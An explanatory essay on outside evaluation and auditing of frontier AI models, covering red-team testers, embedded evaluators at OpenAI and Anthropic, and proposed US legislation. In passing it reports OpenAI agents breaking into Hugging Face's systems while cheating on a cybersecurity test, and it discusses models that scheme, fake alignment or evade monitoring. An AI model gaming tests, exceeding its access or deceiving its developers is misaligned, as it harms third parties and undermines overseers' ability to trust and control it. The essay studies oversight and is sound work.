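GPT-4's testers had less dramatic ways to object, and several spoke to the Financial Times (2023) a month after the launch. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, described biased answers about particular groups. Lauren Kahn, a researcher who examined how the model might help with a cyberattack on military systems, hadn't expected such detailed instructions. The testers who looked at national security disagreed about how safe the model was.

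Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who also tested GPT-4, wanted to change what happens after testers find a danger. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023), he argues that conventional red teaming mostly protects the system being tested, while a model like GPT-4 can also damage things outside it, such as public trust. He thought companies had too little economic incentive to slow down, so society needed to build defences quickly.

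In security, a blue team defends the system that a red team attacks. Ovadya proposed "violet teaming", which would also defend the institutions that the system might harm. Suppose a tester finds that a model can write thousands of convincing fake letters to a government consultation. The company could train the model to refuse, but a competitor's model might still comply. A violet team would use the model to help officials detect organised letter-faking, ideally before the launch.

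A doubtful expert could usefully agree to take part only if someone with access to the model will also work on protecting the people it endangers. OpenAI's plan to give cyber defenders stronger access to GPT-6 Astra follows similar reasoning. But defences take time to build, and a company in a hurry may launch as soon as it has patched its own product. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust, may have no technical defence.

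Ovadya also wanted to change who decides where the limits should be. He favoured citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of randomly chosen people is paid to study a question and make recommendations. On his advice, Meta had run small pilots in five countries on how Facebook should handle climate misinformation. An assembly could consider whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

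### Terms to agree before testing

An expert who decides to take part can ask for written terms. The table gives some possible wording.

| Term | What the agreement might say |
|---|---|
| Wording of the credit | "Tested an early snapshot for 12 hours, on chemistry only. Did not test the launch version or advise on its release." |
| Right to decline being named | "The company will name the tester, or include them in a published count of experts, only if they approve the final wording." |
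| Right to state disagreement | "After launch, the tester may say whether they supported the release and why, without revealing technical secrets." |
| Notice of how findings were used | "Within 30 days of launch, the company will say whether it fixed, accepted or disputed each finding." |

The second term mentions the published count because an unnamed critic can still be counted among "more than 100 experts". But if only the critics decline to be named, the remaining list will look more like a group of supporters.

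The right to disagree publicly is probably the hardest to get, because OpenAI requires testers to get its approval before they publish. But saying "I advised against this release" needn't reveal anything about how the model works, and METR's agreements for its 2026 report show that companies will sometimes give up their right of approval. The expert should also ask for permission to say publicly that they left the project, since the companies in METR's exercise could have left without anyone finding out.

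Telling testers what came of their findings should be easier, because companies already do something similar elsewhere. OpenAI says it aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days and will share noteworthy progress with the people who submit them. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on the gpt-oss tests along with OpenAI's follow-up. Weedon wants companies to also tell the public which risks they chose to address and whether the findings changed anything or were only documented.

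An expert should raise all this before signing a non-disclosure agreement, while it is still easy to withdraw. A company may accept every term if it needs one of the few specialists in nuclear weapons, but if it already has many testers, it can invite somebody else.

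## When an outsider's judgement can count as approval

Taking part in testing is not an endorsement, but an outsider could still examine a model and then endorse its release. Accountants have long distinguished between reporting the results of checks and giving an opinion. A company can hire an accountant to carry out a fixed list of checks, such as comparing 50 invoices with the bank records. The accountant reports what they checked and what they found, perhaps that three invoices didn't match, and gives no opinion on the company's accounts. Accountants call this an agreed-upon-procedures report, and its readers have to decide for themselves whether the three mismatches matter.

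In a financial audit, the auditor chooses the checks, gathers enough evidence to judge the accounts as a whole, and signs an opinion on whether they fairly follow a published set of accounting rules. The opinion can be favourable, favourable apart from a stated problem, or unfavourable. If the company can't or won't supply enough evidence, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, which investors usually take as bad news.

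Most outside testing of AI models is closer to the invoice check. In September 2026, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. METR said it had not assessed whether the model keeps to its intended goals and limits, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI similarly describes third-party assessments as work that confirms its safety claims or adds evidence for them.

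An outsider's opinion can count as approval of a release only if it is about the release itself. Even a favourable audit opinion may be about something narrower. An accountant who signs off a tobacco company's accounts hasn't approved of cigarettes, and an outsider could confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework and still think the launch was a mistake.

### What a verdict on a release would need

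If an outsider declares a model safe enough to release, readers need to know what "safe enough" means. One criterion might be that the model gives a novice no more help towards a biological weapon than textbooks and a search engine do. The criteria have to cover all the serious risks, because a model that meets the biology criterion could still give dangerous help with hacking.

The assessor then needs enough evidence to apply the criteria. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, received four, and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio follows, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. More time alone wouldn't be enough, because tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still hard to build, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment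 in 2026* (2026) describes. An honest assessor will therefore sometimes have to decline to give an opinion, as auditors sometimes do.

An assessor's independence depends on personal ties as well as money. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a firm that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. He is probably right, so a rule against all such ties would leave very few assessors. Disclosure and a ban on the more serious conflicts are more realistic.

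A favourable report is stronger evidence if the assessor was also free to publish an unfavourable one. If a developer hires ten assessors and can block their reports, the public could read three favourable reports and never learn of seven unfavourable ones.

Finally, the verdict needs consequences. An assessor who carelessly approves a dangerous model should have something to lose, such as a licence, and an unfavourable verdict should affect the developer. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic alone could decide whether to follow that advice. If a developer can launch a model regardless of the assessor's verdict, the launch doesn't show that the assessor approved.

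Anthropic has published its own four conditions for outsiders who evaluate leading models. According to Infobae, they are expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Expertise is a sensible addition, since an evaluator has to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. But the list omits criteria and consequences, which an evaluator needs to turn good findings into a verdict that matters.

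Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter in September 2026. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. According to Reuters, the signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies, and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reports that they also argue an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

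### Three weeks inside OpenAI

The pilot by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI shows how much evidence an embedded evaluator can get. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of each nonprofit examined the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) says the evaluators had access to the company's internal code, the monitor's configuration and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

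OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators on site, and the evaluators worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Their findings also apply only to the system as it stood on 21 July, because OpenAI was already changing it.

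The evaluators had much better evidence than outside testers usually get, but they were answering a much narrower question than whether to release a model. Only OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public got the limited summary described earlier. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

A similar exercise at Anthropic suggests that some of this material can come out later. METR (2026) describes how one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. Anthropic received a 26-page report. At first, only some of METR's other staff could read it, and only in redacted form. In May 2026, METR published more detailed findings in its Frontier Risk Report.

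### Accenture's two jobs at Anthropic

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. The work would be led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which had tested models including OpenAI's o1.

Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly. An unfavourable report could therefore hurt Accenture by annoying a client and making the products it promotes less attractive.

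NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. When asked, Accenture pointed to the press releases, and Anthropic didn't respond. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, did tell Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical", because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports.

Financial auditors have long faced the same problem, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Faculty may do excellent work at Anthropic, and a large consultancy has staff and experience of corporate controls that a small nonprofit lacks. But under the standard in the evaluators' open letter, Accenture's other business disqualifies it if significant. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not settled how evaluators should be funded or what they should report, and it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

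### The argument over who controls the reports

Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have changed.

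Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

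The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. They have discussed having staff watch embedded teams at work and stopping evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Supervision may protect trade secrets, but employees may speak less freely if a colleague is listening. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would make it harder to compare companies and would tie each evaluator more closely to one of them.

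It is hard to decide what to publish when the same fact is both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. For example, a detail of how a developer rewards a model in training could help a competitor and also explain why the model cheats. If the developer had to approve the whole text, it could settle every such case in its own favour. A narrow right to redact is much easier to defend if the evaluator can tell readers that something important is missing.

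Evaluators may also restrain themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

OpenAI redacted the outside reviewers' report, and the reviewers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

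The archive was too large for two or three investigators to read in six days, which made their access to it less useful. According to Mother Jones, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material and warned that the agents' judgement was much worse than a human researcher's.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the strongest of the 2026 arrangements. Anthropic has given six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those its own risk assessors use. Anthropic employees can talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, Infobae reports. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

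METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories the two defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered. The six METR staff members work under enforceable agreements that keep their work separate from the rest of METR's staff, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

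This is the top level of a three-level system:

- At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing.
- At the middle level, evaluators get more information and can publish without asking.
- At the top level, currently only METR, evaluators also get access equivalent to an employee's.

The lowest level may conflict with SecureBio's own rules, which don't let developers remove a result because it is unfavourable. Perhaps Anthropic's approval covers only confidential information. If it covers more, SecureBio would have to break its rules or turn down the work.

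By the five conditions, METR has very good evidence and considerable freedom to publish. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it uses developers' models for free and needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep working on its premises. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. However, a bank can't remove its examiners, and a banking regulator can order the bank to change its behaviour.

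The agreement doesn't set criteria for a release, but METR has begun to develop criteria for judging a developer's arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses the main claims in Anthropic's February risk report along three stated dimensions, starting with the adequacy of the information. It also marks where its conclusions rely on evidence the public couldn't see. According to METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report in October and November.

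These reviews are closer to an audit opinion than a list of jailbreaks is, because METR judges whether someone else's claims are well supported. But they don't amount to approval of a launch. A section on automated research covers one kind of risk, and METR could find Anthropic's argument there entirely convincing without having a view on whether Anthropic should sell the model.

### OpenAI's four assessors

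On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its embedded evaluations. The table lists each organisation's main task and a known limit on its work.

| Assessor | Main task | A known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
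| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Covers less than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and results about internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity to find faults during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

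Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most like an audit. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers and that models haven't tried to do so during internal use. Because Apollo has published the claims in advance, readers can check whether it reached a conclusion on each. OpenAI may remove confidential details, even if they support a conclusion, but it can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that too.

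Goodfire's work looks more like consulting, since its purpose is to help a client rather than settle a question for the public, though it will publish some of what it learns. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, if they can settle its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend to continue with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would include information on how test results are used in release decisions. None of the other published plans mentions release decisions so directly.

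Critics immediately asked whether this was what Altman had promised in September. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but argued that the access was nothing like an employee's. The pilots are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He added that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin called the work with METR extremely narrow but said the collaborations were reasonable in themselves.

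Mother Jones made a similar case, adding that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine disclosed that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. It also pointed to METR's view that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI says access should depend on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it as offering "deep access" and "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, with longer engagements to follow, and says they support its commitments under September's White House accord. It argues that the rules must balance access against security and confidentiality.

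Access to some of an employee's resources, for a few weeks or months and with staff chosen by the company, falls short of employee-level access, so OpenAI hasn't yet kept its promise. It may still do so, and it didn't claim that the November agreements fulfilled the promise. Four focused assessments could also teach the public more than one embedded team with no clear question. But assessors with a fixed scope are less likely to find a problem nobody had thought to ask about, and finding such problems is a large part of the case for embedding them.

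The argument was sharper because OpenAI had just fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced the firings on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the decision wasn't about safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

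All three had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, according to Mowshowitz, and all criticised the November terms for making it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled that during his last week at the company, he saw outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given what Altman had already promised.

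Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals without seeing what the three employees shared and what the rules allowed. A company that opens its systems to evaluators needs rules about sensitive information, and it can't ignore serious violations. But whether or not these dismissals were justified, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may now tell an assessor as little as possible. Apollo can't report what nervous employees never tell it, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

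### What laws and the accord require

No agreement described so far lets an outsider stop a release. The main public commitments and rules don't either, although some come closer than others.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, assessment by an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the outsider's task as assessing whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This gives the outsider a criterion, but the company decides what is intended, so a weak filter would pass if it blocked exactly what its designers meant it to block.

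President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so criteria may follow. The accord doesn't require a favourable assessment before a launch, and the board committee's duty is to make sure the company fixes problems.

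The EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the act. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose the most serious risks. A company can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. Before release, the company itself must also judge the remaining risk acceptable.

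California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a favourable opinion, and a developer that barely used outsiders could apparently comply by disclosing that.

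The nearest thing to an audit of AI risk is in a bill that Congress hasn't passed, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, with supporters from both parties. One of its two separate checks would require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to determine whether they had substantially complied with their own safety frameworks. The lead auditor would have to sign the results. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee couldn't depend on the outcome, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a joint business group like Accenture and Anthropic's would count.

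The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. It would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough and whether the company had followed them. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer couldn't hide a bad one. It would also have to describe any limits on its access.

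The bill's criterion for these assessments is that a developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Weighing benefits against remaining risk is close to what executives do when they decide on a release, but it is hard to do consistently, because two organisations could agree on every test result and still disagree about the value of faster medical research.

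After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it had responded or intended to respond to the organisation's recommendations. The organisation would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. It could therefore give a favourable opinion based partly on a promise, but would have to issue a new report if it later found that the developer's account was no longer accurate.

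The bill's publication rules are stricter than those in most of the private agreements. The developer would have to publish each report within 30 days. It could redact text only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets and security, and would have to describe and justify what it had removed. The government could see the full text and review redactions that seemed too broad.

The bill is less demanding about what the organisation would risk by being wrong. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Investors can often sue a financial auditor over much less serious failings. Some protection from lawsuits makes sense, because no insurer could easily cover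 a catastrophe and few organisations would apply for a licence without that protection. The developer would also choose its own verification organisation, so it would have a reason to look for a lenient one.

The bill wouldn't require a favourable opinion before launch. A large developer would have to register with the government and pay a fee before developing or deploying a frontier model, and publish a report on each new model by the time of release. If a verification organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding.

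An organisation might conclude that a developer's safeguards were inadequate without thinking that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill itself wouldn't automatically stop sales in that case, and later regulations would determine when corrective action became compulsory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has campaigned for independent verification and supports the bill, asked for a change that would let the government push companies to fix known weaknesses earlier.

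The bill would also replace some state rules and stop states from adding their own requirements for auditing catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the bill is aimed partly at California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December. Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, the biggest developers wouldn't need their first verification organisation until a year after the government had licensed one with room to take them on.
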